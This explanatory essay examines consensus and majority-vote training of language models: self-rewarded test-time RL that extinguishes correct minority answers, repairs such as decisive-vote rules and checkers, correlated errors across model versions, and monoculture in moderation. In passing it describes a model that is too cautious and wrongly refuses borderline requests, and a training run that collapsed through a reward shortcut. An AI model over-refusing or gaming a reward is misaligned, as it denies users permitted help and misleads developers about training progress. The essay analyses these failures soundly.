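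Further training can narrow the gap between how often a single answer is right and how often at least one of many is right by eliminating correct minority answers instead of making them more common. Shen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one set of contest problems, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer. Afterwards, its single answers were right 49.5% of the time, and at least one of 32 answers was right on 50.0% of the problems. When they instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, the figures were 88.2% and 95.0%.

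*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of the problems were solvable before training and stayed so, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% were newly learned. With one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, correct answers made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority answer was still changing, but only 3.3% once it had settled. This model got worse on more than half of the MATH-500 problems, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because larger gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

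Wilson and colleagues found a much better balance between wrong majorities corrected and correct ones lost. After 20 training steps, the majority answer had become correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it was initially wrong, while only 4.4% of the initially correct majorities had become wrong. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same problems, whereas Wilson and colleagues tested on problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when training returns to the same questions.

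The strength of the model matters too. Qwen3-4B, which could already solve about three quarters of the MATH-500 problems, got worse on only 0.8% of the full set. Today's best models are far stronger than any in these experiments, so their majority answers would rarely be wrong on such problems. Their majority answers could still be wrong on questions that are as hard for them as contest mathematics was for the small models.

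### Repairs

One remedy is to label a question only when the vote is decisive. Yan and colleagues reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next by more than 12.5 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 votes per question, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 16.8% to 26.9%. With 64 votes, the improvement was smaller, from 19.0% to 22.8%, which is what we'd expect if the rule mainly guards against unlucky samples. The rule doesn't filter out wrong answers that win by a wide margin, such as the one in Shen and colleagues' example, which has 56% of the votes and a 25-point lead.

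The method also penalises an answer with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was more uncertain than average while writing it. This removes many errors in mathematics, but it could remove a correct answer that the model wrote with high uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests, though two of its runs collapsed. They concede that no method can generally detect a wrong but decisive majority without outside information.

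Outside verification supplies such information. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a language model turn each solution into a short program, run it, and compare the output with the solution's result. Solutions that pass this check get extra votes. In Shen and colleagues' example, if only the ten correct answers passed and each counted double, the correct result would win by 20 votes to 18.

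Shen and colleagues instead train a checker on a separate set of problems with known answers, concentrating on majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are correct. If the checker rejects the most common answer, it considers the runner-up. If it rejects both, no answer earns a reward. On one fixed set of responses, this cut the number of rewards for wrong answers by 73%. The gain in accuracy depends on the quality of the checker. When the model in training had 1.7 billion parameters, a checker of the same size raised its accuracy on contest problems from 56.1% to 57.1%, while a checker with 4 billion parameters raised it to 59.4%.

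Du, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Consensus*, look for better labels without outside help. At each step they copy the model and train the copy briefly to avoid its dominant answers. They then choose the label by the harmonic mean of an answer's share in the original, $p_0$, and in the copy, $p_1$:

$$\frac{2\,p_0\,p_1}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If answer A gets 60% of the original's votes but only 10% of the copy's, it scores 0.17. Answer B, with 30% and 40%, scores 0.34 and becomes the label. This scoring favours answers that remain common after a disturbance to the model, but a deeply ingrained mistake may remain common too.

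A separately trained partner could provide more independent evidence. *Co-RL* (2026) trains two models on each other's majority answers, which comes closer to a vote among alternative versions. The paper proves that a model learning from its own vote reinforces the answer it already favours. When two models learn from each other, each moves towards the answer the other favours, so training still reinforces a mistake they share.

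Lin and colleagues use the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps in which a question's winning answer changed, as a warning sign. While the rate is high, their method shrinks the rewards and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If a question was once contested and one answer now dominates, the method skips some of the updates on that question. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

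Ye and colleagues address the shortcut behind their collapsed run by blocking the training signal from the words of the final answer, so that training can change only the reasoning before it. They still reward an answer according to how many samples agree with it. On all three of their models, accuracy came within 0.7 points of the accuracy reached by training with correct rewards.

The table shows how much five of these repairs raised average accuracy over plain majority rewards. Each paper used its own models and tests, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

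| Repair | Source | Smallest and largest gain across models, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Label only decisive votes | Yan and colleagues | 0.7 to 7.9 |
| Give extra votes to checked solutions | Liao and colleagues | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Consult a copy trained away from the dominant answer | Du and colleagues | 0.7 to 3.6 |
| Act on the flip rate | Lin and colleagues | 2.1 to 5.1 |
| Block training on the final answer | Ye and colleagues | 0.3 to 2.6 |

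Several of the largest gains from Yan and colleagues' method came in cases where ordinary majority training failed. On one test, their method reached 43.1%, while majority training peaked at 10.8% and then got worse.

### Questions without an answer key

These researchers could recognise a collapse because they had the correct answers. If a developer used majority rewards to teach a model which posts to remove, they would see agreement and reward rise whether the training was succeeding or failing. Open-ended tasks often provide no independent evidence, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on such evidence.

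The feedback loop needs only answers that a program can count, such as "permit" and "remove", so it would work the same way on value-laden questions. But with only two possible verdicts, mistakes can't scatter across many different answers, so a wrong label makes every reward for that question wrong, because all the wrong verdicts earn 1 and all the right ones earn 0. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. If the vote were right on 37% of two-verdict questions, only 37% of the rewards would be right.

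Errors of judgment are more likely than arithmetic slips to lean the same way. A model that is too cautious, for example, will wrongly refuse many borderline requests for much the same reason. Majority rewards would then resemble Wilson and colleagues' length rule more than their random errors, and adding more requests wouldn't cancel the mistake. They expect the method to fail where misconceptions are widely shared.

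Outside verification is the hardest fix to apply to questions such as whether a joke is hateful, because no program can work out the answer. A trained checker would need examples with agreed verdicts. Decisive-vote rules and flip-rate alarms don't require known answers, so a developer could use both. But a low flip rate doesn't show whether the answer that disappeared was a mistake or a sound minority judgment.

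When a question has several acceptable answers, training a model towards only the most common one is a mistake, even if that answer is correct. For example, two replies to a moral dilemma may both be reasonable, but a majority reward treats the less common one as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies such questions and argues that training must preserve the variety of correct answers as well as estimate which answers are correct.

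Rewarding the majority answer can also make a model's final answer arbitrary. Suppose a model permits a request 52% of the time and refuses it 48% of the time. In a vote of 64 samples, with ties broken by a coin toss, refusal will win about 37% of the time. When refusal wins, training pushes the model towards it, which makes refusal more likely to win the next vote. A second run from the same starting model, with different random samples, could end in permission instead. Each finished model might give the same answer every time, so asking it repeatedly would no longer show that the decision had been close.

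## Does consensus remove arbitrariness or only hide it?

Consensus training aims for an answer that would survive retraining, and not just one that stays the same when someone asks again.

Suppose a moderation model takes down a comedian's post. If the platform deployed a single version, the decision may have depended on the random order of the training data, which the comedian can't contest. If it deployed a model that matches the consensus of many versions, a retrained model would probably have taken the post down too, and would treat a similar post the same way next year. The verdict then depends on the data, the written policy and the training method, which people can inspect and challenge. The comedian can object that the annotators misread the joke, and other users can guess from past verdicts how their own posts will fare. Consensus also limits a developer's ability to train 40 versions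 and quietly release the one that is most lenient toward a favoured party.

Real students match their consensus only partly. But even a perfect match would leave some problems.

### Mistakes that every version makes

Versions trained on the same data pick up the same slant, and training can make it stronger. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes a model fine-tuned on survey answers, 60% of which matched the Democratic majority and 40% the Republican majority. Of the model's answers that matched either party, 72% matched the Democrats. When the researchers reversed the proportions, 26% did. Training amplified the majority opinion with all three seeds, and for this model and method the result typically varied by about 4 points between seeds. Averaging five versions would reduce that variation to about 2 points, but it would not remove the 12 points that training added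 to the majority's share.

When the models answered without reasoning first, amplification appeared in every model and for all three divisions the researchers studied (party, education and religion). It was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Nobody decided that a 60% majority should get 72% of the answers, so the extra share is arbitrary too.

Distillation can pass on such a lean through unrelated material. The researchers took pairs of teachers with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on the answers. On average, the two students' leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers' for every student model and every test. The effect was small. The teachers' scores differed by 63 points on average, and the students' by 1.5 to 5.6 points.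 Still, leaving political questions out of the transfer set may not keep a shared lean out of the student.

Training with more random seeds can't make up for missing data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe a case where the training data include nobody from a small group of qualified people, so every model may reject that group. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people misses it 37% of the time, and then a hundred seeds may do no better than one. A sample of 5,000 misses it 0.7% of the time.

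Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how far mistakes overlap in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which studies language models that judge which of two answers is better. Between judges that differed only in training seed, errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If the average correlation is ρ, the errors of *n* judges average out only as well as those of

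$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.37, five versions are worth about two independent judges, and no number of versions is worth three. The formula describes how steady the average is, and it doesn't predict how accurate a vote would be.

Consulting different developers' models may not help much. Hossain and colleagues gave 300 pairs of answers from a collection of safety preferences to three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models matched the reference label 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote matched it only 68% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same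 wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models in pairs. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The paper also introduces a way to prove some shared errors without an answer key, by asking each model about a claim and, separately, its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share a mistake. A developer could do the same with "this post should stay up" and "this post should come down".

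The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A model trained to avoid contradictions makes nearly all its mistakes that way, so training for consistency can remove the evidence of a shared error without correcting the error.

One defence of consensus is that a single version would usually make the shared mistakes too. Averaging also makes a shared slant easier to measure, since a single run often isn't enough to establish whether a model has a bias at all. A developer who finds the common cause can correct it. In the survey experiments, the researchers took eleven models whose leanings ran from one extreme to the other and gave them a second round of supervised fine-tuning. Every model reached an even score with some training mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Training on balanced pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead left most of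 the original lean in place.

### Which versions get a vote

A developer who wants the consensus of a model's versions has to decide which versions to count. In this invented example, a drag performer greets a friend online with a word that others use as an insult. The platform bans demeaning language, which could mean language that a typical reader would find demeaning or only language that the writer meant to be demeaning. The platform could also take its training labels from the general public or from gay annotators. For each combination of definition and label source, it trains five versions with different seeds. The table shows how many of the five would remove the post.

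| Reading of the rule | Labels from the general public | Labels from gay annotators |
|---|---|---|
| What a typical reader would find demeaning | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| What the writer meant as demeaning | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Suppose the platform currently uses the general public's labels and the typical-reader rule. A consensus over seeds alone removes the post by 4 votes to 1. If the platform adds versions trained on gay annotators' labels but keeps its reading of the rule, the post stays up by 6 to 4. If it instead adds versions that use the other reading but keeps only the public's labels, the post comes down by 6 to 4. With all 20 versions counted, the post stays up by 14 to 6.

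The outcome also depends on how the versions are weighted. Under the typical-reader rule, the platform might give the gay annotators' versions only a quarter of the weight because they represent fewer of its users. It would then remove the post, with 60% of the vote in favor of removal.

Even the judgement that models agree unusually often depends on which models one counts. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 exam questions. The models' errors looked strongly correlated, but most of the correlation vanished once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others. Some of the overlap described above may therefore come from hard questions that even unrelated models would get wrong.

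But researchers using this analysis have to infer how hard each case is from the models' own answers. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues trained models to predict people's incomes. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the researchers analysed only the forests, the errors seemed independent. Adding other types of model, which made different mistakes, revealed the errors that the forests shared. A developer who compares only versions from one training process may have the same problem, because any case that all the versions get wrong looks hard.

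A developer can give reasons for its choice of versions, but not for its choice of random seed. For example, a platform can argue that the people a word is aimed at are the best judges of its use, and users can dispute that. Consensus can therefore replace a random outcome with a decision the developer has to answer for, if the developer publishes which versions it counted and how it weighted them. Trying several pools of versions and keeping the one with the most convenient verdicts is no better than choosing a seed that way.

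### When the evidence doesn't settle the answer

Some models don't depend on a seed. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an input's features into a probability, normally has one best solution for a given dataset, so all retrainings on that dataset agree. In *Observational Multiplicity*, George, Needell and Ustun (2025) ask whether such a procedure resolves the conflict between competing models or only hides it.

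The labels a model is trained on are partly luck. A borrower with a 20% risk of missing a payment either misses one or doesn't, and the data record only what happened. Similarly, a post that 60% of people would call toxic gets whichever label its annotator chose.

George and colleagues define an input's *regret* as the variance of the model's prediction when someone redraws the training labels from their true probabilities and retrains. In their simplest example, *n* cases have identical features, unrelated to anyone else's, and the same probability *p* of a positive label. The regret is then about

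$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With 20 posts of a kind that 60% of annotators would call toxic, the regret is 0.012, so the predicted probability would typically move by 11 points from one set of labels to another. About one time in eight, it would fall below 0.5, changing the classification. With 2,000 such posts, it would typically move by 1 point. Comparing models trained with different seeds would show perfect agreement in both cases.

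George and colleagues also estimated regret for a model that predicts missed payments, using data on 13 million American home loans. For 98% of the loans, new labels would typically move the prediction by less than a percentage point. In the most extreme case, the figure was about 15 points. Borrowers who had missed a payment were more likely to have unstable predictions.

Nobody can observe the labels that another draw would have produced, so the researchers estimate them by treating the model's probabilities as the true ones. They draw new labels from those probabilities, retrain, and repeat this many times. The method fails for a model that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, because the redrawn labels never change and the estimated regret is zero for everyone. A student trained to copy a majority vote with full confidence would have the same problem. A student trained on the average probability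 keeps some record of which verdicts were close, and a developer can publish that record alongside the verdicts.

The developer can also collect more labels where regret is highest. In one test, on breast-cancer data with simulated labels, three well-chosen extra labels improved the model about as much as adding the remaining half of the dataset. But if people split 52 to 48 on a question, more labels can only measure that split more precisely, not settle the question.

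### The same answer everywhere

Several companies that train towards consensus on similar data will tend to reach the same verdicts, including the same wrong ones. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this kind of uniformity is the real moral problem. They call a decision arbitrary if it fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when an employer interviews only people with purple shoelaces. Applicants have no general right that employers pursue their own interests well. But if every employer applies the same foolish rule, an applicant may be shut out of a whole field of work. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman therefore worry less about arbitrariness than about uniformity, which they would break up by, for instance, randomising some decisions.

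If they are right, the arbitrariness that consensus training removes was not wrong in itself, and the training may worsen a real wrong by making it more likely that every employer rejects the same person. Suppose three versions each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If three employers each use a different version, all three reject the applicant 0.8% of the time. If all three use the majority vote, they do so 10.4% of the time. To get the benefit of such variety, Cohen and colleagues study how to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail the same person.

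Variety among versions also helps people who make harmful requests. Suppose each version instead has an independent 20% chance of wrongly permitting such a request. Someone who tries three chatbots, each using its own version, gets help from at least one of them 48.8% of the time. If all three chatbots follow the majority vote of those versions, the figure is 10.4%.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that uniform algorithms needn't exclude more people. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left without a job however the firms rank them. With random rankings, each candidate's risk is one in three whether or not the firms share a ranking. Uniformity may also make discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes trace back to one algorithm. In the paper's simulations, firms that all used the average of many estimates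 hired better candidates than firms that each relied on their own. The simulations assumed that errors in the estimates were independent, which Hossain and colleagues' results make doubtful for versions of one model.

The reply about exclusion also works only if the number of places is fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. They contrast hiring with film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. Moderation is more like the awards, because removing a post from every platform does not open a place for another. Creel and Hellman's worry is therefore stronger for moderation and refusals than for hiring.

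Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously: if everyone shares the same information and picks whatever looks best, a good option that starts badly may never get another chance. They prove that, in the long run, separate groups that learn independently are more likely to find out which of two options is better. Similarly, if every platform removes a certain kind of joke, none will learn whether readers would have minded it.

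People or AI models can be alike in some ways and differ in others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) argues that programmers who use AI can come to share arbitrary technical defaults while still solving problems in different ways. Two chatbots could likewise refuse with the same stock sentence but disagree about what to refuse.

A popular chatbot gives all its users the same answers, however its developer trained it. If it is a single version rather than a consensus of many, everyone who asks gets an answer that depends on one random seed. That is hard to justify by Creel and Hellman's standard, because the decision is applied at scale without a reason. A consensus provides a reason, which is that most models trained on the same evidence gave the same answer. The more mistakes those models share, the weaker that reason is.

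## When does consensus suppress a rare but correct judgment?

Voting removes an answer that only a few versions give, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a news article quotes a slur to report on the politician who said it. Nine of eleven versions of a moderation model take the article down and two leave it up, so a student that matches the majority takes it down. That is a loss only if the two were right, and for a value-laden input "right" can mean at least three things:

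- On a careful reading, the platform's rule permits the article, because the rule bans attacks on a group and reporting an attack isn't one.
- The people concerned would accept the article on reflection. Members of the group that the slur targets might want it to stay up once they knew why it quotes the word.
- Taking the article down is morally wrong, whatever the rule says and whoever agrees with it.

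A developer can test the claim about the rule by having trained reviewers read the policy and the article without seeing the models' verdicts, argue over their differences and settle on an answer, provided the rule is clear enough to have one. Researchers can partly test the claim about reflection by asking people for a verdict, giving them the facts and the arguments on each side, and asking again, though the result will depend on whom they ask and who presents the arguments. No experiment measures moral truth. The nearest thing to evidence is whether a judgment survives criticism and fits with judgments people are surer of.

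Nearly all the experiments on when combining models overrules a correct minority use questions with known answers, such as what a photograph shows. They show when this happens, but not how often a minority is right about moral questions.

### When most versions are wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about majorities in 1785. If *n* voters (an odd number) judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

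$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

As voters join, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and falls towards 0 if each is right less than half the time. With eleven voters, the majority is right 75% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

Both halves of the theorem can apply to one model, because its accuracy varies across inputs. For example, each version might be right 90% of the time on nine tenths of inputs and 20% of the time on the rest, perhaps quoted slurs and in-jokes.

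| | Easy nine tenths | Hard tenth | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Majority of 11, independent errors | 99.97% | 1.2% | 90.1% |
| Majority of 11, same outcome for all versions on half the inputs | 95.0% | 10.6% | 86.5% |
| Majority of 11, same outcome for all versions on every input | 90% | 20% | 83% |

If errors are independent, then out of every 1,000 inputs, the vote gets about 90 more right on the easy part and about 19 fewer right on the hard part. Overall accuracy rises by seven percentage points, so a developer who looks only at that figure has no reason to suspect that accuracy on quoted slurs has fallen.

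In the lower rows, the versions' errors are correlated. In the third row, the versions are either all correct or all wrong on a random half of each group of inputs, and err independently on the other half. Voting then has a smaller effect, whether it helps or harms. In the last row, the versions always agree, so there is no minority to overrule.

A developer can't tell how much harm to expect by measuring how strongly errors correlate across all inputs. Even in the second row, any two versions' errors have an overall correlation of 0.31, simply because both versions tend to fail on the hard tenth. That is slightly below the correlation Hossain and colleagues found between judges that differed only in training seed. But a model with the same accuracy and the same correlation could be always right on about 60% of inputs and right 57% of the time on the other 40%. On every input, most of its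 versions would be right, so the accuracy of a large enough vote would approach 100%. In the hard-tenth example, no vote exceeds about 90% accuracy.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses a test of this kind, in which a model answers each question twice, to calculate the best and worst results that voting could produce. This range narrows what to expect, but finding out which correct judgments would be outvoted still requires known answers for the hard cases.

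*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) proves that adding votes can also turn a gain into a loss when some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, so that a single answer is right 65% of the time on average. A vote of three raises this to 66%, but a vote of eleven lowers it to 62%, and accuracy approaches 50% as the vote grows very large. A developer who saw an improvement with three versions and added eight more would do worse than with one.

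Real models behave this way too, at least across repeated samples. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers per question from each of two small language models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The largest drops were 46 or 47 percentage points, and large gains on a few other questions offset these losses.

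Bahuguna measured Qwen's confidence by how strongly it preferred the answer it gave to the next best option. Answers that disagreed with the most common one were typically still extremely confident, with odds of at least 700 million to one. Among answers to the same question, correct ones were no more likely than wrong ones to have a very large margin, so a rule that gives confident dissenters extra weight would have had little basis for favoring the correct ones.

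### One accurate model among many

It also matters whether the same versions are right each time. In the hard-tenth example, each version may get a different fifth of the hard inputs right by luck. Deploying one version would then preserve some correct answers, but nobody could tell which ones or justify them. Or one version in five may have learned to recognise a quotation and get the whole hard tenth right. That version would score 91% and the others 81%, so any decent test would identify it.

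A developer can easily overlook a useful skill that matters less often. If the hard inputs were 1% of the total, the skilled version would score only one point higher than the others, and the developer would probably attribute the difference to noise. Averaging it with four others would then discard the only version that had learned the skill.

Eaton and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a training process usually produces uninformative models and very rarely a perfect one. Suppose one model in 1,000 is perfect, and the best anyone can do with the others is to predict 0.5 for every yes-or-no question, which gives a squared error of 0.25. Two developers each build a stack, the weighted combination of models that best fits known answers.

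With five models each, both stacks almost certainly consist of uninformative models, yet they agree almost perfectly. Doubling a stack to ten models lowers the expected error only from 0.2488 to 0.2475, and the expected squared distance between the two stacks' predictions is at most four times that drop, or 0.005. With 1,000 models each, a stack has a 63% chance of containing the perfect model, so one developer's stack may contain it while the other's doesn't, and disagreement is far higher. With 5,000 each, both stacks almost certainly contain it, so they agree again, now on the right answers.

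Models agree with each other long before they are accurate, and their disagreement rises for a time as they get closer to the truth. Stacking, which uses known answers to decide how much weight each model gets, puts all the weight on a perfect model as soon as one appears. In an equal vote, that model would have one vote in a thousand. When a moral question has no agreed answers, a developer can't use stacking and has to rely on the equal vote.

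### Which groups gain and which lose

Rare judgments often concern particular groups of people or kinds of input, so experiments that break accuracy down by group offer some indirect evidence. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, distilled an image classifier into another of the same design. Compared with training on the labels, distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten hardest of 1,000 categories by 2.6 points. With a different kind of model and census data, distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

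The cause seems to be confident mistakes by the teacher, which the student copies and sometimes makes worse. Where the teacher did well on every category, distillation helped even the hardest categories. Each of these students had one teacher, but a consensus target that is confidently wrong about some kind of post would presumably do the same damage.

Averaging several models looked more promising at first. In *FAIR-Ensemble*, Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) combined 20 image classifiers that differed only by chance. Accuracy improved most on the categories that single networks classified least accurately. With one network design, it rose from 26.2% to 38.7% on the ten worst categories and from 89.2% to 90.3% on the ten best. Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst categories kept improving well beyond that.

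The most striking result came from classifying hair as blond or dark in celebrity photographs, with very few blond men in the training data. Accuracy on blond men rose from 9.4% with one network to 21.8% with 20. Under the jury theorem, accuracy would have fallen if all the photographs of blond men had been equally hard, so some must have been much easier than others.

Even then, a majority vote can at most double the networks' average accuracy, because it gets a photograph right only when at least half of them do. The rise was larger than that, so either the single network was less accurate than average, or averaging probabilities let networks that gave the right answer a high probability outweigh those that gave wrong answers lower probabilities.

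Later work found that the gains can also go to people who were already better served. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays and combined them in groups of ten. In judging whether a person was young or old, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points. But recognition of the target age group improved only among men, which widened the gap between men and women by 1.7 points. In some other tasks, gaps narrowed or hardly changed.

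Schweighofer and colleagues traced the difference to disagreement, since averaging can help more where the networks' predictions differ. They tested this with pictures of shirts and T-shirts. In one group, each input showed the same picture twice, and in the other, it showed two different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could rely on either picture in the second group, so they disagreed more there, and only that group gained from averaging. The same explanation fits Ko and colleagues' results, because their networks disagreed most on the hardest categories.

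Besides disagreeing, the networks must tend toward the correct answer. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) turn this into a condition that a developer can check. The condition uses recall, the share of real cases that a classifier finds, such as the share of diseased patients it flags. If every member of an ensemble finds more than half of a group's cases and their errors are independent, the majority vote does at least as well for that group as the members do on average. The guarantee fails below one half. The researchers therefore adjust each member to reach a minimum recall for every group before taking the vote.

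Small groups need a margin for error. With *m* cases from a group for checking a member and *n* cases in later use, the recall to aim for is

$$r_{\min}=0.5+\frac{z}{2}\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1n},$$

where *z* is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. With 100 cases in each set, a member should find 62% of them. With 25 in each, it should find 73%. A platform worried about quoted slurs could apply the same test to the share of acceptable quotations that each version leaves up. If most versions leave up fewer than half, training on their majority verdict is likely to make matters worse.

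Two studies show why the gap between groups is a poor measure on its own. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) examines distilled speech-recognition models in 27 combinations of model, numerical precision and dataset. Gaps between demographic groups narrowed in 21 of them, but the distilled models made more mistakes overall in all 27 and served every group worse. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a distilled model found a larger share of the positive cases in every racial group than its teacher did, yet the largest gap in error rates between those groups grew from 0.431 to 0.490. Some of the groups had perhaps 20 people. To find out whether consensus training suppresses correct judgments about a group, a developer should compare that group's accuracy before and after training.

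### Dissenters who turned out to be right

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of unpopular opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that a silenced opinion may be true, that even a mostly false one may contain some truth the prevailing view lacks, and that people forget the reasons for beliefs they never hear challenged. In 1688, for example, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a written protest against slavery. Quaker meetings referred it to higher meetings without acting on it, and the region's Quakers didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776. A consensus of models trained on the colonists' writings would surely have sided with the meetings.

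The philosopher Evan Williams argued in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that our society is probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. Most past societies did, and there are so many ways to be wrong about who matters, what harms them and what we owe them that we would be lucky to have avoided every mistake.

These arguments apply only partly to versions of a model. The Germantown protesters wrote down their reasons, whereas a lone verdict from a version that differs from the rest only in its seed is usually due to chance. If nearly everyone today is wrong about something, nearly all the versions will be wrong about it too, so the vote will reflect a shared error rather than suppress a minority judgment. The comparison is closer when versions learned from different annotators, because a few versions may then reflect what a minority of people believe for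 good reasons.

Mill was also defending the right to be heard, which doesn't require that dissenters win. A platform can enforce the majority's reading of a rule and still publish the minority's. It would be more dangerous to train new models on the consensus answers of old ones. The minority view would then appear less often in each generation's training data, until no version gave it.

Against all this stands the plain fact that most rare judgments are mistakes. The hard-tenth example shows how the odds depend on the size of the minority. With 11 versions and independent errors within each group of inputs, the smaller side is right this often:

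| Split | 10 to 1 | 9 to 2 | 8 to 3 | 7 to 4 | 6 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the smaller side is right | 6% | 13% | 26% | 44% | 56% |

When ten of eleven versions agree, overruling the lone dissenter is right 94% of the time. But when the vote is six to five, the minority is right slightly more often than the majority, because such close votes come mostly from the hard tenth of cases, where most versions are wrong.

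That seems to contradict a theorem in *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) that majority voting is the best possible rule for equally accurate voters. The theorem assumes that, given the right answer, voters make mistakes independently. That assumption fails when some inputs are hard for every version, because the versions then tend to make mistakes on the same inputs.

Experiments on questions with known answers mostly favour the majority too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 answers that one strong model wrote to each question. On every benchmark with room for improvement, choosing by agreement with other models was the best method that didn't use the answer key. On one set of problems, this method chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the model's own majority answer.

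*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for groups of five models across ten benchmarks. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, the group's most common answer was correct 78.1% of the time, and the best member scored 84.7%. Using the group's most common answer was therefore more accurate than choosing a member at random but less accurate than using the best member, and identifying the best member requires an answer key.

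### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to detect a well-informed minority without an answer key. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this expect to be outvoted, because they realize many others don't know it, while people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. "No" therefore gets more votes than people expect, and the rule selects it.

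Prelec and colleagues construct two idealised cases to show that votes and confidence aren't enough. One concerns whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. The last few rows follow from their assumptions about what voters know.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
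| Yes votes expected by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes expected by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average expectation | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for the two cities, but the correct answers are opposite, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions distinguish the two cases, because the yes vote for Philadelphia was 67%, below the predicted 81%, while the yes vote for Columbia was higher than predicted.

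Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough voters, the rule selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. The proof assumes that voters share the same background knowledge, reason correctly from what they know, and understand how votes would split if each answer were true. If everyone's evidence is misleading, the rule will select a wrong answer.

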